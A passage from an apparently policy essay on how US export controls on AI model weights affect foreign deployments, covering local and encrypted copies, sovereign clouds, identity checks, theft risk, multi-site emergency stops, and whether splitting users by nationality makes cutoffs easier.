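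A local copy could still improve the provider's legal position. If the weights reached Frankfurt lawfully before the order, and German users receive only the model's answers, the provider could argue that it is no longer transferring anything. That argument is untested, and the provider would have to risk prosecution at home to make it.

A service might also be able to send encrypted weights to a German data centre. Under the export regulations, sending unclassified software abroad generally doesn't count as an export if strong encryption protects it all the way and nobody else has the key. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the exemption probably doesn't cover running it there. The regulations would treat knowingly giving a German trustee the key much like giving it the weights.

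Sovereign clouds address a different legal risk, which is US access to data. AWS answers several questions about the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data that American providers hold, but none about export controls. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* reports that Microsoft executives told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that they could not guarantee that data in EU centres would stay out of reach of US agencies. Keeping a service running against the US government's wishes is harder than keeping a file private, because the service needs updates. Only a model without American weights, such as one a country builds for itself, clearly avoids the re-export rules on weights.

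### Privacy, theft and emergencies

Identity checks create records that somebody can steal or misuse. An outside company, Persona, stores the documents and selfies from Claude's checks, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, though Anthropic can consult them, for example in an appeal. Using an outside company doesn't remove the risk. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who breached one of its contractors might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos.

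A proof that reveals only nationality would be much safer than a stored passport. But it would still make asking for users' nationality normal, and a government might later ask for lists of accounts by country. A provider that collects attributes only for the accounts that need them, such as those using a cybersecurity edition, would have less data to hand over, but it would also be less prepared for an order that covers all users.

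Extra copies of the weights are another risk. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year. With ten independent sites, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A single theft could put the model beyond the reach of any later order. The calculation makes a worldwide service look slightly safer than it is, because the service may already keep copies at many sites. But foreign trustees and new contractors would still give access to people the developer doesn't employ.

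The same arithmetic applies to an emergency stop. If each of ten sites has a 99% chance of shutting the model down within an hour, the chance that all ten do is about 90%. A cloud that can run indefinitely without outside help would protect Europeans from a badly drafted American letter, but that independence would be dangerous if the model were attacking hospitals.

Providers could reduce this conflict with a contract that requires a local operator to obey any stop that also applies in the home state, and lets the operator demand reasons for a stop aimed only at its own region. The contract would not override US law, but it would give everyone a rehearsed procedure for the case where delay is most dangerous.

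### Would segmentation make it easier to cut off foreigners?

Legion, members of Congress and many American security specialists objected to the June order. Many of them would have had less reason to object if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners.

Suppose a worldwide withdrawal costs American users $40 million a day, and cutting off foreigners costs the United States another $5 million a day in lost sales and diplomatic trouble. With a shared service, officials should give the order only if they think it is worth more than $45 million a day. With a segmented service, the threshold falls to $5 million, so they could justify cutting off foreigners for much weaker reasons, and for longer.

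The events of June give this argument some support. American institutions got Mythos 5 back before foreign partners did, while Fable 5, whose users nobody had divided by nationality, returned to everyone on the same day. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two models differ in other ways and Mythos is the more dangerous.

Other export controls fit the pattern. The limits on selling advanced chips to China began in October 2022 and are still in place more than four years later, though their form has changed. The limits don't directly harm American buyers of those chips.

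But harm to Americans did not stop officials from acting in June, and some of them apparently wanted the models offline for everyone. Domestic protest may have shortened the outage, but it didn't prevent it. Foreign customers' other ally is the company that sells to them. American software firms campaigned against the encryption rules of the 1990s because they were losing sales abroad. The government eventually gave way, but that took most of a decade, a very long time to go without a frontier model.

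The argument is therefore probably right about switches that sort people by nationality or country, but it is a weak reason to keep every service indivisible. Doing so would leave a hospital in Ohio exposed so that its complaints might protect one in Madrid, and the protection would fail whenever officials were willing to cut off both.

Turning off specific functions avoids most of this problem. If a provider turns off cybersecurity work for everyone, American security firms lose it on the same day as foreign ones and have the same reason to object. A novelist in Madrid can keep using the model, and the provider doesn't need to check her nationality.
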